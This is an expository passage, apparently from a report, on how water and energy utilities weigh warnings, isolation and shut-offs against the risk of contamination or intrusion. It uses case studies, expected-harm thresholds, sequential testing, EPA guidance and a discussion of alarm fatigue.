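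Published tests found none of the chemical in the drinking water. EPA's *Drinking water confirmation sample results* (2016) covers ten samples and adds that twelve reports of possible symptoms remained unconfirmed. TCEQ's *Drinking water sample results* (2016) covers twenty more. The more sensitive of the two laboratory methods could detect the chemical at about a fiftieth of the toxicologists' action level. But officials collected the TCEQ samples nine days after the restrictions ended, when the city had flushed its pipes, and the laboratory had not validated its new methods. The results are good evidence that the water was clean in late December but much weaker evidence about the days before the warning. They don't support the statement by KSAT, a Texas television station, that officials had confirmed the contamination.

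The warning was probably unnecessary, though it is hard to fault officials for issuing it given what they knew that evening. If it was necessary, it came a week late, because TCEQ (2016) dates the suspected backflow to 7 December. The more harmful failure may have been the delay, since someone could have used that week to sample the water near the suspected source, before the concern extended to the whole city.

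In Sydney, officials had laboratory results from the start but had to decide whether to believe them. On 21 July 1998, the city's water company received positive results for *Cryptosporidium* and another parasite, *Giardia*, from routine samples taken six days earlier. The samples came from a system that supplied more than three million people. *The 1998 Sydney Water Crisis (A)* (Padula, 2005) reports that by 26 July, one central site had 376 *Cryptosporidium* and 3,952 *Giardia* per 100 litres. The company's plan classed anything above one per 100 litres of filtered water as a major incident.

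Sydney Water warned customers in part of the city centre on 27 July. On 29 July, high readings at a large reservoir made a purely local fault implausible, but the company decided to warn customers in only part of the system. When the health department announced a wider warning anyway, the company's chairman tried to get the media to withdraw it. The wider warning took effect the next day. New readings led to further alerts in August and September, and the last one ended on 19 September.

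McClellan (1998), in *Final Report Volume 2*, found no identifiable illness and could not verify the parasite counts because the laboratory's work had serious problems, but he still considered the warnings appropriate. In *Second Interim Report* (1998), he had judged the decision of 29 July by what officials knew at 7:30 that evening. The readings were high, the cause was unknown, and the contamination might have come from the treatment plant that fed the whole system. The infection could also kill people with weak immune systems. In his view, these facts outweighed the risks of needless alarm and of scalds from boiling water. He thought concern for the company's reputation had influenced the narrower warning.

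Specialists later disagreed about what had been in the water. One critic blamed poor laboratory work and concluded that there had never been a threat. Cox, Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *Sydney 1998*, concluded that the contamination was real and that floodwater had carried pulses of parasites rapidly through the reservoir and into the plant. Changes in the water's chemistry were consistent with that account. Both sides could be partly right, since a laboratory can miscount parasites that are really there.

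Many of the parasites may also have been dead. McClellan suggested that old animal waste or treated sewage sludge could have released many dead ones, which would explain high counts without illness. The warnings can't fully explain the lack of illness, because people had been drinking the water for days before the first city-wide alert. In mid-August, after more high readings, an expert panel decided against an alert when tests showed that the parasites were dead. Testing whether parasites are alive is therefore more useful for deciding whether to issue an alert than counting them again.

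In a smaller case in September 2026, one water sample in Kalamazoo, Michigan, contained *E. coli* and another, from nearby, contained coliform bacteria, which can indicate contamination. The city told a large part of the metropolitan area to boil its water over a weekend. Businesses closed and restaurants threw food away. Repeat tests at both places were clean, as were all the others, and officials could not say whether there had been a real threat (McNeill, 2026, *Unknown if any public health threat with Kalamazoo boil water advisory*). Later samples can't establish what was in the pipes earlier, so the city may never find out whether the warning protected anyone.

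### Suspected and real intrusions

In February 2021, an operator at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to control acidity, jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. The operator set it back, and nobody was hurt. Three days later, the county sheriff and city officials announced that someone had tampered with the plant remotely.

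Two years later, the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant*. The former city manager called the incident a "non-event" and said the employee who reported it had probably caused it. A water industry security group had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 and typed extra zeros. WUSF's *Official says 'hack' of Oldsmar city water treatment plant in 2021* goes further, concluding that the intrusion apparently never happened. The FBI's statement does not establish that, and the sheriff's office said its case was still open.

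The operator was right to restore the setting under either explanation, because doing so was quick and easy and did not interrupt anyone's water. The public announcement was harder to take back. American officials cited Oldsmar for two years when they argued for grants and new security rules. Some of those measures may well have been worthwhile, since the plant was running an operating system that Microsoft no longer supported, but the incident was weaker evidence for them than it seemed.

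The intrusion at Colonial Pipeline was real, but the company did not know how far it had spread. On 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its business systems. Little more than an hour later, operators had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that June that the company had wanted to keep the malware away from the systems that control the pipeline. Investigators found no evidence that it had reached them. The pipeline restarted on 12 May, after thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

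Colonial's decision was defensible if the company could not tell whether the intruder had reached the control systems. A reliable barrier between those systems and the business network, and a quick way to check it, might have made the shut-off unnecessary. Fuel in storage tanks and filling stations kept drivers supplied for the first days, an advantage most utilities lack. A power company has no such reserve in its customers' homes, and a water company has only what is in its tanks.

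### What people lose when service stops

The water warnings in these cities left the pipes full, so firefighters could still use the hydrants. A shut-off also takes away fire protection and sanitation. A West Virginia water company had to choose between the two in January 2014, when a coal-cleaning chemical leaked into a river just upstream of the intake that supplied about 300,000 people. The company kept the intake open and told customers to use the water only for flushing toilets and fighting fires. It argued that closing the intake would have drained the system and left no water for either use. Researchers at Marshall University estimated that the emergency cost the local economy $61 million in the first month, even though the water stayed on.

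Losing pressure can also contaminate clean water, because dirty groundwater can enter pipes through cracks and joints. *Breaks and Maintenance Work in the Water Distribution Systems and Gastrointestinal Illness* (Nygård et al., 2007) followed Norwegian households after repairs and burst pipes that had cut the pressure. In the following week, 12.7 per cent of these households reported stomach illness, compared with 8.0 per cent of households elsewhere. Closing a valve because of suspected contamination could therefore cause some of the illness it is meant to prevent.

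Dialysis patients are among the first people a shut-off endangers, because their treatment needs both electricity and large amounts of clean water, usually three times a week. The best evidence comes from storms, which also disrupt transport and hospitals. *Dialysis Care and Death Following Hurricane Sandy* (Kelman et al., 2015) found that about 1.8 per cent of dialysis patients in the area affected by the 2012 storm died within 30 days, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 per cent in two comparison groups. Some clinics had treated patients early because they knew the storm was coming. *Early Dialysis and Adverse Outcomes After Hurricane Sandy* (Lurie et al., 2015) found that those patients had 28 per cent lower odds of death. They may have differed from the others in ways the study did not measure, but the result suggests that even a day's notice makes a shut-off less dangerous.

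*Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than expected during the August 2003 blackout, an increase of 28 per cent. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths were from disease, and a death certificate for a heart attack seldom mentions a power cut. *Power Outages and Community Health* (Casey and colleagues, 2020), a review, linked power cuts to carbon monoxide poisoning, often from generators, and to illness from heat, cold and spoiled food.

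In February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts during a severe freeze because demand was about to bring down the whole grid. Millions of people lost electricity, many for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds from hypothermia, while BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 from the rise in total deaths. Neither figure separates people killed by the power cuts from those who would have died of the cold anyway. The order was probably still right, because an uncontrolled collapse could have left the state without power for weeks.

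Gas is slow to restore, so a monitor that closes a gas valve by mistake can't restore service just by reopening it. In January 2019, a loss of pressure led the utility National Grid to shut off gas to about 7,500 customers in and around Newport, Rhode Island, in freezing weather. Technicians had to visit each building to close its valve and return later to relight the appliances, which took about a week.

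### Cutting power to prevent wildfires

Californian power companies regularly cut off customers to prevent fires that might never have started. They switch off lines in dry, windy weather, when a damaged line can start a fire. In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut off more than 700,000 customer accounts in one shut-off and more than 900,000 in another. Michael Wara, an energy-policy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that the first shut-off could cost up to $2.5 billion, although the figure depends heavily on how many of the accounts belonged to businesses.

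Leaving the power on can also do great harm. In November 2018, PG&E warned customers of a shut-off and then called it off. One of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The planned shut-off may not have prevented the fire, because the line that failed was a high-voltage one that the company's shut-off programme did not cover at the time. In October 2019, the Kincade Fire started near a high-voltage line that PG&E had left on while it cut power to homes in the area, so residents there had both a shut-off and a fire.

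After a power shut-off, crews inspect the lines and record damage that might have started a fire if the power had been on. These records are better evidence about a precaution than most water utilities ever get, but they don't show how many fires the damage would have caused or how many people those fires would have reached.

The health effects are less clear. In 2019, a Californian man who relied on an oxygen machine died minutes after a preventive shut-off began, but the autopsy attributed his death to heart disease. Shut-offs may also lead more people to buy fuel-burning generators, which keep medical equipment running but can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. In *The Effect of Public Safety Power Shut-offs on Climate Change Attitudes and Behavioural Intentions*, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed Californians and found that those who had lost power were more inclined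 to buy one.

### How the harms compare

A warning is usually much less harmful than a shut-off, so it deserves its own column when we compare the consequences of being wrong.

| | Missed contamination | Unnecessary warning | Unnecessary shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most | Young children, old people and people with weak immune systems | Restaurants, other businesses and people who can't easily boil or buy water | Dialysis patients, people who rely on electrical equipment, and anyone whose building catches fire |
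| How fast | Within hours for some poisons, about a week for *Cryptosporidium* | At once, but mildly | Within minutes for some medical equipment, within days for dialysis |
| How severe | From mild illness to many deaths | Mostly lost money and time, with some scalds | From inconvenience to deaths, especially in extreme weather |
| Can it be undone? | Most people recover, but some die or have lasting damage | Mostly, once the warning ends | Service returns, sometimes after days of flushing or relighting, but some injuries are permanent |

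In water systems, missed contamination has the worst outcomes, but a needless shut-off can also kill, and often different people. Shutting off the water is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice. Most of the people who died in Milwaukee had AIDS, whereas a long shut-off could kill someone on dialysis who never drank from the tap. An hour without water is a nuisance for most households, but a day without it can close a hospital. Delaying a shut-off by an hour matters much more if the contaminant is a fast poison than if it has already been in the pipes for a week.

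In the Cincinnati simulations, warnings prevented most of the deaths from a slow-acting germ but far fewer from a fast-acting poison. Warnings cost far less than a shut-off, but they achieve little in the middle of the night, when few people hear them. Boiling water doesn't remove most chemicals and can concentrate some of them, so a monitor that can't distinguish bacteria from chemicals can't determine which warning to recommend.

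### Why hindsight misleads in both directions

Hindsight tends to make operators look careless after a missed event and alarmist after a precaution, even if the evidence was equally strong both times. After an outbreak, the early signals look obvious. People remember the cloudy water in Milwaukee on 23 March and forget the earlier cloudy water that harmed nobody. After an unnecessary warning, the clean test results make officials look foolish, although they did not have those results when they had to decide. Even a warning that works can look unnecessary, because nobody falls ill.

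The records also have gaps. A large outbreak attracts investigators, but Washington's survey could have missed thousands of cases, and a smaller town might never conduct one. Missed events are therefore more common than the list of famous outbreaks suggests, and milder on average. The harm from shutting off water is also poorly measured. Most studies concern storms or power cuts, and few count the hours people spend fetching water, the care they postpone or the strain on those who look after someone at home. Economic estimates give the most weight to businesses, because lost sales are easier to measure than harms such as a disabled person missing a bath.

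A utility can reduce some of this bias if, before the test results arrive, it records what it knows, how likely it thinks a real event is and why it chose its response. Software can easily save the readings and the estimated probability when the decision is made. Reviewers can then judge a closed valve or a dismissed alarm on the evidence available at the time. They should also review decisions to do nothing, because otherwise they will study only the shut-offs that drew complaints and the missed events that put people in hospital.

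## When to investigate, warn, isolate or shut off

The action threshold for a response is the probability of a real event above which the response does more good than harm. Rough estimates of how much harm the response would cause in a false alarm and how much it would prevent in a real event are enough to calculate it.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a harmful event is under way. F is the harm of acting when nothing is wrong, and H is the net harm that acting prevents when the event is real. H is "net" because it subtracts any harm that the action itself does during a real event, such as cutting off a hospital. On average, acting prevents p × H and causes (1 − p) × F, so it does more good than harm when:

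p × H > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose that isolating the district of 20,000 people for a few hours does 1 unit of harm if the water is clean, and prevents 49 units if it is contaminated. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold is the same for any action that prevents 49 times as much harm in a real event as it causes in a false alarm.

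The rule is to act when the odds of a real event exceed F to H, which here is 1 to 49. If contamination occurs once in 20 years, as assumed earlier, the evidence has to raise the odds for any given hour by a factor of about 3,600 to justify isolation. A single alert in Cincinnati raised them by a factor of about ten.

F and H change with circumstances. If a heatwave raises F to 5, the threshold for isolation rises to 9 per cent. If the likely contaminant would give only a few people upset stomachs and H is therefore 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. If isolation would make a real event worse, H is negative and no probability justifies isolation. A monitor with a fixed threshold will therefore act too readily on some days and too slowly on others.

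Some closures do almost no harm at first. EPA's *Incident Action Checklist* for contaminated rivers and wells advises utilities to work out in advance how long an intake can stay closed before customers suffer. With full tanks, that might be most of a day. If F is 0.01 for the first few hours and H is still 49, the threshold is about 1 in 4,900, so a utility could reasonably close the intake on weak evidence of a spill upstream. As the tanks empty, F rises, and the utility needs stronger evidence to justify the same closure. It can make the tanks last longer by asking customers to stop watering their lawns.

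### A milder option raises the bar

A do-not-drink notice does less harm than isolation if the water is clean, but it protects fewer people if the water is contaminated. Suppose the notice does 0.1 units of harm if the water is clean (F) and prevents 30 units of harm if it is contaminated (H). Issuing the notice is then better than doing nothing when the probability of contamination is above about 0.3 per cent.

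Isolation prevents 19 more units of harm than the notice in a real event and causes 0.9 more in a false alarm, so it is the better choice only when the probability of a real event is above 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 19), or 4.5 per cent. The table gives the average harm each response prevents, minus the harm it causes.

| Probability of contamination | Isolate | Do-not-drink notice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
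| 0.1% | −0.95 | −0.07 | Neither |
| 1% | −0.50 | +0.20 | Notice |
| 3% | +0.50 | +0.80 | Notice |
| 6% | +2.00 | +1.71 | Isolate |
| 20% | +9.00 | +5.92 | Isolate |

At a probability of 3 per cent, isolating the district is better than doing nothing, but issuing the notice is better than either. A monitor that compares isolation only with inaction would close the valve and do more harm than necessary. Investigation doesn't disturb customers, so it can continue at every probability in the table.

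The more effective the notice is, the more it raises the threshold for isolation. At three in the morning, it might reach so few people that H is 5 instead of 30. The threshold then falls back to 2 per cent, because the notice is hardly better than doing nothing.

### When a test is worth waiting for

Suppose the probability of contamination is 6 per cent, the higher of the two Cincinnati estimates for a cluster of alerts from sensors, complaints and health data. If we leave the notice aside, isolating at once prevents 2.00 units of harm on average. The utility could instead send a technician with a field test that detects 90 per cent of contaminated samples (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of clean ones (its specificity).

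There is a 5.4 per cent chance that the water is contaminated and the test is positive, and a 4.7 per cent chance that the water is clean and the test is positive anyway. A positive result therefore raises the probability of contamination to 53 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to 0.7 per cent. If the utility isolates only after a positive result, and the delay loses a fraction d of the benefit, the average harm prevented is:

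0.054 × 49 × (1 − d) − 0.047 × 1

This equals 2.00 when d is about 0.23, so waiting for the test before isolating is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than about 23 per cent of H. If the benefit of isolating falls steadily to zero over ten hours, the utility can wait a little over two hours, which is barely enough for a full investigation. If a poison does its harm in two hours, the utility can wait only 27 minutes.

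A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. In this example, if the probability before testing is above about 16 per cent, even an instant test would not be worth waiting for, because a negative result would still leave it above the 2 per cent threshold for a shut-off. If the probability is below about 0.1 per cent, a positive result would not raise it to 2 per cent. Between these limits, a quick check can prevent a needless shut-off of a whole district.

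Issuing the notice first makes waiting safer, because the notice secures most of the benefit at once and the delay risks only the extra 19 units from isolation. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as it loses no more than two thirds of those 19 units. The utility should keep the notice in place after one negative test, since the probability would still be 0.7 per cent, above the notice's threshold of 0.3 per cent. A second, independent negative would lower the probability to about 0.07 per cent, and the utility could then lift the notice.

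The time of day also affects the risk of waiting. *A Dynamic Simulation-Optimization Model for Adaptive Management of Urban Water Distribution System* (Rasekh and Brumbelow, 2014) simulated a release of arsenic at midnight into an imaginary city of about 147,000 people. It assumed that people drink at five set times, starting at 7 a.m., so nobody swallowed any arsenic for seven hours. Real people sometimes drink during the night, but a utility that receives an alarm at 3 a.m. can still use the quiet hours to test the water and prepare a notice for people to see when they wake. Meanwhile, the contaminant keeps spreading, so a later closure will contain less of it.

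### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

Evidence seldom comes as a single test result. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War as a rule for when to stop collecting it. An investigator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations. The investigator concludes that the water is contaminated if the product passes an upper bound, concludes that it is clean if the product falls below a lower bound, and otherwise takes another sample. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss, the upper bound is roughly (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower bound is roughly β ÷ (1 − α).

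With α at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, the bounds are 95 and 0.05. If each sample gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a positive multiplies the product by 4 and a negative divides it by 4. The investigator declares contamination once positives outnumber negatives by four, and declares the water clean once negatives outnumber positives by three. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average.

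However, Wald's bounds do not account for the base rate. If the probability of contamination was 1 in 10,000 before the first sample, four positives in a row raise it to only 2.5 per cent. That probability justifies isolation if the alternative is doing nothing, but not if the utility can issue a notice. A monitor should therefore start from the prior odds and stop sampling at thresholds that reflect F, H and the harm of each further delay.

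Wald's test also assumes that the water is either contaminated or clean throughout, whereas a monitor is looking for a change that could begin at any moment. The theory of quickest change detection deals with this problem by seeking the shortest delay between the change and the alarm, given a limit on false alarms. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Without the reset, months of normal readings would push the total far below zero and delay the alarm after a change.

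Raising the CUSUM limit reduces false alarms much more than it delays real ones. Suppose chlorine falls by one standard deviation and the noise in each reading is normally distributed and independent. Making false alarms ten times rarer then delays detection by about five readings, or nine minutes at one reading every two minutes. If chlorine falls by two standard deviations, the added delay is a little over two minutes. Neighbouring readings in a real pipe tend to err in the same direction, so the true delays would be longer. Even so, raising the limit is worthwhile where a utility can wait another ten minutes.

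### EPA's levels of confidence and impact

Few utilities have figures for p, F and H when an alarm sounds. EPA's *Guidance for Responding to Drinking Water Contamination Incidents* (2018) uses words instead. It asks staff to rate how confident they are that contamination has occurred, and separately how serious the consequences could be. The scale for confidence has the three levels already familiar from the Cincinnati pilot:

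- **Possible:** staff have an indicator of contamination, usually just one, and have ruled out equipment faults, mistakes in procedure and normal variation. They look for more evidence. EPA expects only a small percentage of these cases to go further.
- **Credible:** other evidence supports the first indicator, or the first indicator is strong by itself. The utility expands its investigation and responds according to the likely impact and the consequences of doing nothing.
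- **Confirmed:** a laboratory has found the contaminant, or the evidence as a whole is overwhelming. The investigation ends and the clean-up begins.

Impact can be low, medium or high. In the response plan template that EPA published with the guidance, low impact means something like a bad taste on a single block with no known health effects. Medium impact includes minor illness and skin irritation.

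Two examples show why the ratings are separate. Potassium permanganate, a treatment chemical, can turn water pink. If some remains in the treated water, staff can be certain of the contamination, but the risk to health may be small, so the utility tells its customers and lets them keep using the water. When someone makes a vague verbal threat to put a "toxin" in the supply, confidence is low but the consequences could be severe. EPA suggests that such a threat may justify an aggressive investigation and preliminary steps such as isolation.

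In the formula, the permanganate has a high p and a tiny H, while the threat has a low p and a large H. A monitor should apply EPA's advice on the threat carefully. If one such threat in a thousand is real, isolation is justified only if it prevents about a thousand times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a hoax. Isolating a storage tank that nobody needs that night could easily meet this test, but closing the only main into a district would be much harder to justify.

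EPA tells utilities to respond while they investigate and to reassess the response as evidence arrives. They can make minor operational changes early, but should make significant ones only when their confidence that contamination has occurred and its potential impact justify them. When a situation could seriously harm people's health after brief exposure, American law requires the utility to consult its regulator within 24 hours about notifying the public. This requirement can apply before anyone has confirmed contamination.

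The scheme's ratings are ambiguous, which matters if software is to apply them. EPA's criteria for impact include the number of people who could fall ill, which is a reason to act, and the effect of water restrictions on customers, which is a reason to hesitate. Both push the rating towards "high". Unlike a person who remembers why an incident got that rating, a program that receives only the word can't tell which reason applies. The words for confidence are also vague, since one engineer might call a 2 per cent chance "credible" and another might require 50 per cent.

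Utilities could fix both problems when they write their plans. EPA encourages them to adapt the confidence levels, and its template already has a table for planned responses and their effects on customers. Staff could add a range of probabilities to each level and estimates of F and H to each response.

### How closing valves can spread contamination

The threshold for isolation is valid only if closing the valve contains the contaminant. In many networks, water can reach a street by several routes, and closing one changes the flow in the others. Suppose an eastern and a western main run side by side, connected by a small pipe, and contaminated water is moving down the eastern main. If an operator closes a valve just ahead of it, the treatment plant still pushes water down the eastern main, so the contaminated water flows through the small pipe into the clean western main.

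Crews have to close every way out to contain the water. *Heuristic Approach for Operational Response to Drinking Water Contamination* (2008) describes a method that maps the area to isolate and lists the valves to close. The method accounts for how far the water will travel before crews arrive, but assumes well-placed sensors and known flows. Valves can also fail to close. *Valve Distribution and Impact Analysis in Water Distribution Systems* examines how each failure enlarges the isolated area and cuts off more customers. F is therefore uncertain until the crews have finished.

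Opening or closing a valve can also dirty clean water, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It can speed up or reverse the flow in a pipe, stir up deposits and carry them to customers. If a monitor closed a valve and its sensors then recorded cloudier water, it could mistake the effect of its own action for further evidence of contamination. It should at least discount signals that its action was likely to cause.

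The district in the running example has only one main, so closing it can't send contaminated water along another route, but it does cut off every customer. In a network with many loops, isolating a small area may leave most customers with water, but it is harder to predict where the contaminant will go.

Warnings can move the contaminant too. *An Agent-based Modeling Framework for Sociotechnical Simulation of Water Distribution Contamination Events* (Shafiee and Zechman, 2013) modelled an imaginary city in which households could cut their water use by up to 42 per cent when people fell ill or heard about the danger from others. With large doses of potent chemicals, so many people cut their use that water in some pipes reversed direction. The utility took no action in this model, but an official notice would presumably have a similar effect, and sooner. Engineers who plan to issue a notice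 and then close valves should predict flows using the lower demand they expect after the notice.

### What simulations show about shut-offs and staged responses

In *Risk-based public health impact assessment for drinking water contamination emergencies*, Bixler, Collins and Mo modelled a tanker spilling 30 cubic metres of an organic chemical into a river just upstream of a small town's water intake. The town resembles a real one in New England. It has about 15,000 people and can also draw water from a reservoir and a well. Its treatment plant could shut down, switch to the other sources, add more coagulant (a chemical that makes particles clump together) or add powdered carbon to absorb the chemical.

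Shutting down was the best single action, but how much it disrupted supply could depend on the season. When demand was low and the river was high, it reduced the harm to health by 84 per cent compared with doing nothing, and stored water met all the town's needs. When demand was high and the river was low, it reduced the harm by 68 per cent and could leave 32 per cent of demand unmet.

Switching to clean sources did more harm than doing nothing at many of the times tested, even though it sounds safer than shutting down. The plant sets its chemical doses to suit the incoming water, so after a switch it could treat the contaminated water already in its tanks less well. Adding carbon and then shutting down gave the best results. If the plant had to keep running, the best choice was to add carbon and then switch sources.

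The researchers conclude that two measures generally work better than one, but that this depends heavily on which two. On average, the combinations reduced harm by 78 per cent in the low-demand case and 50 per cent in the high-demand case. Shutdown alone reduced it more in both cases. In the high-demand case, one combination in ten led to more harm than doing nothing, usually because the plant had started with extra coagulant, which did little.

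In Rasekh and Brumbelow's imaginary city, the managers first believed that the arsenic had entered at a treatment plant and later traced it to a single pipe junction. The computer chose three hydrants for flushing out contaminated water and three points for adding red food dye, which warns people at the tap. The best locations for both changed with the suspected source. *Modeling a Hydraulic Response to a Contamination Event* likewise found that the success of flushing depends on how well engineers know where the contaminant is. Flushing in the wrong place can draw contaminated water into clean areas.

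Dye did about twice as much good as flushing in this simulation, and the two together did best. That ranking depends on the amounts of dye and water that Rasekh and Brumbelow chose. Dye also warns anyone who looks at a glass of water in the middle of the night, when they might miss a text message. A false alarm would ruin laundry and frighten people, so using dye presumably requires stronger evidence of contamination than issuing an ordinary notice.

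Both simulations assume that the water is contaminated and count only the harm from drinking it. They help to estimate H, but they can't show whether a shut-off is justified at 2 per cent, because that also depends on F. To estimate F, researchers could simulate the same responses with clean water and record the dry taps, lost pressure and missed dialysis sessions. *Stress testing water distribution networks for cyber physical attacks on water quality* (Nikolopoulos and Makropoulos, 2021) presents a simulator that combines contamination with attacks on the control system and can model isolating or flushing a district in response. Utilities could use such a simulator to test whether automatic isolation still works when an intruder controls some of the equipment.

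### Should a utility shut off when in doubt?

A simple argument for caution is that missing a real poisoning is worse than shutting off clean water, and a careful operator should risk the lesser mistake. By this argument, the operator should shut off the water when in doubt.

The first premise is usually true of water, and the 49 to 1 example relies on it. But harmless pink water is better than no water, and so is mildly contaminated water when there is a fire nearby.

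The second premise fails because it leaves out how often each mistake happens. At Cincinnati's rate of false alerts, a utility that isolated an area after every alert would make 16,560 needless shut-offs in 20 years, or more than two a day. In the example's units, those shut-offs would do 16,560 units of harm to prevent 49. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless shut-off, preventing one miss justifies at most 49 needless shut-offs.

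The argument also compares a shut-off only with doing nothing. If a notice is available, isolation is justified only above a 4.5 per cent probability of contamination, instead of 2 per cent, and the option of a quick test can raise that threshold further. The argument also assumes that a shut-off is safe, but it can leave hydrants dry and draw dirty groundwater into the pipes.

Finally, a rule of shutting off the water whenever there is doubt doesn't account for people who want it shut off. If a utility is known to follow this rule, an attacker only has to create doubt, which is much easier to do with a phone call than by poisoning the water. WaterISAC's *Operational Resilience*, a notice from the American water industry's security group, reports that violent extremists have increasingly called for attacks on water supplies with poison. These calls are a good reason to investigate threats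 seriously, but they may also lead to more hoaxes. Under this rule, each successful hoax would encourage others and make alarms less reliable.

A utility can require evidence outside the attacker's control before it cuts anyone off. Until then, it can guard the site, take samples and isolate a spare tank, none of which gives a hoaxer the shutoff they want. If the threat is real, waiting delays the shutoff somewhat, and the utility can weigh that delay as it would the delay for a field test.

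#### The precautionary reply

Someone who favours shutting off could answer that averages are a poor guide when one possible outcome is catastrophic and irreversible. Versions of this idea, known as the precautionary principle, appear in many laws and treaties. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

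That wording requires the measures to be cost-effective, so a monitor still has to consider F. H can also account for catastrophes. Suppose that one real event in a hundred involves a fast poison, and that isolation would then prevent 5,000 units of harm instead of 49. The average H rises to about 99, and the threshold for isolation falls from 2 per cent to 1. If the signal points specifically to such a poison, H is close to 5,000 and the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. The precautionary reply is a valid objection to a monitor that bases H on a typical event, because that monitor would miss these lower thresholds.

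A more ambitious version, which philosophers call maximin, rejects averages and picks the option whose worst case is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, has defended this rule for a limited set of cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, people care little about gains beyond that, and the other options could end in disaster.

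Monitoring a water supply meets some of these conditions. The probabilities are poorly known, since the estimate for a cluster of alerts in Cincinnati could be anywhere from 1 to 70 per cent. But shutting off the water doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, because a building could catch fire or a dialysis clinic might have to close. Maximin would also mean never opening the valve, since it counts only the worst case and contamination is possible even when every sensor is normal. Gardiner avoids this by considering only realistic threats, but that requires a threshold again, because someone has to decide how probable a threat must be to count as realistic.

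Irreversibility is a better reason for caution, because it favours actions that the utility can undo. An operator can reopen a tank an hour after closing it, but can't reverse the harm once people have drunk contaminated water. This supports brief closures on weak evidence when stored water can keep the taps running and a test result is due soon. This reasoning is much weaker for gas, which takes days to restore, and for a district with one water main, where even a short closure can lower the pressure enough to let in dirty water.

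### Can harms to different people be added together?

F and H are totals, so calculating them requires adding a lost morning's business to a child's illness, and one person's illness to another's. Bixler and colleagues use disability-adjusted life years, a standard public health measure that adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighted by severity. Critics object that some uses of the measure value a year of a disabled person's life less than a year of anyone else's. That objection matters here because a needless shut-off is most dangerous for people who depend on medical treatment.

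Adding up harms also allows many small ones to outweigh a large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon argued that the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as his pain. If Scanlon is right, no number of missed showers could justify leaving one person to be poisoned.

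This doesn't justify shutting off whenever in doubt, because needless shut-offs also cause deaths, and those harms are as serious as poisoning. Most people who accept Scanlon's example agree that numbers matter when the harms are of a similar size, so the utility still has to compare the likely deaths on each side. It could leave mere inconvenience out of F, which would lower the threshold, though not to zero.

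Scanlon's technician is already in pain, whereas the residents face only a risk. If the probability of contamination is 1 per cent, and contaminated water would make one resident in twenty ill, each resident has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling ill. Many would accept that risk to keep their water on, especially if a notice let them choose bottled water. Parents of a newborn or someone with a weak immune system might not. A notice lets these people avoid the tap water without the utility shutting off everyone's supply.

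A single total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A utility could report expected harm separately for groups such as dialysis patients and infants, so that the decision-maker can see when one group would bear most of it. Utilities can also reduce the conflict by preparing. In its checklist, EPA tells them to keep a list of hospitals, nursing homes, dialysis clinics and other critical customers. If the utility can get a water tanker to the dialysis clinic before it closes the valve, F falls, and weaker evidence can justify isolating the district.

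## How repeated false alarms change the way people respond

A utility's thresholds for isolating a district or issuing a notice are based on the assumption that a technician will investigate the alert, an operator will close the valve, and residents will stop drinking the water. If years of false alarms have made any of them slower or less willing to act, H (the harm that acting prevents) is smaller than the utility expects. This problem is usually called alarm fatigue, meaning a slower, weaker or absent response after many alarms, most of them false.

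*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. The studies measured it most often with questionnaires, and only six observed alarms or behaviour directly. Much of this literature therefore records how tired of alarms people feel, which may not match how they act.

At least four different problems go by the same name, and they need different remedies.

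| Problem | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory overload | Noise and interruptions make it hard to notice or think about any alarm | Fewer or quieter alarms of every kind |
| Distrust | After false alarms, people doubt everything the system reports, including its true alarms | More reliable alarms, and an explanation of each false one |
| Reasonable response to low predictive value | People know that most alarms are false and put other work first | Stronger evidence behind each alarm, or quicker checks |
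| Alarm flood | One real fault sets off dozens or hundreds of alarms within minutes | Grouping and ranking |

An operator who finishes repairing a pump before looking at a chlorine alert may have correctly judged that the alert was probably false, rather than be showing alarm fatigue. The Cincinnati figures suggest that one alert in many thousands is real. If so, telling that operator to take alarms more seriously would delay the repair and add little protection.

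### Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

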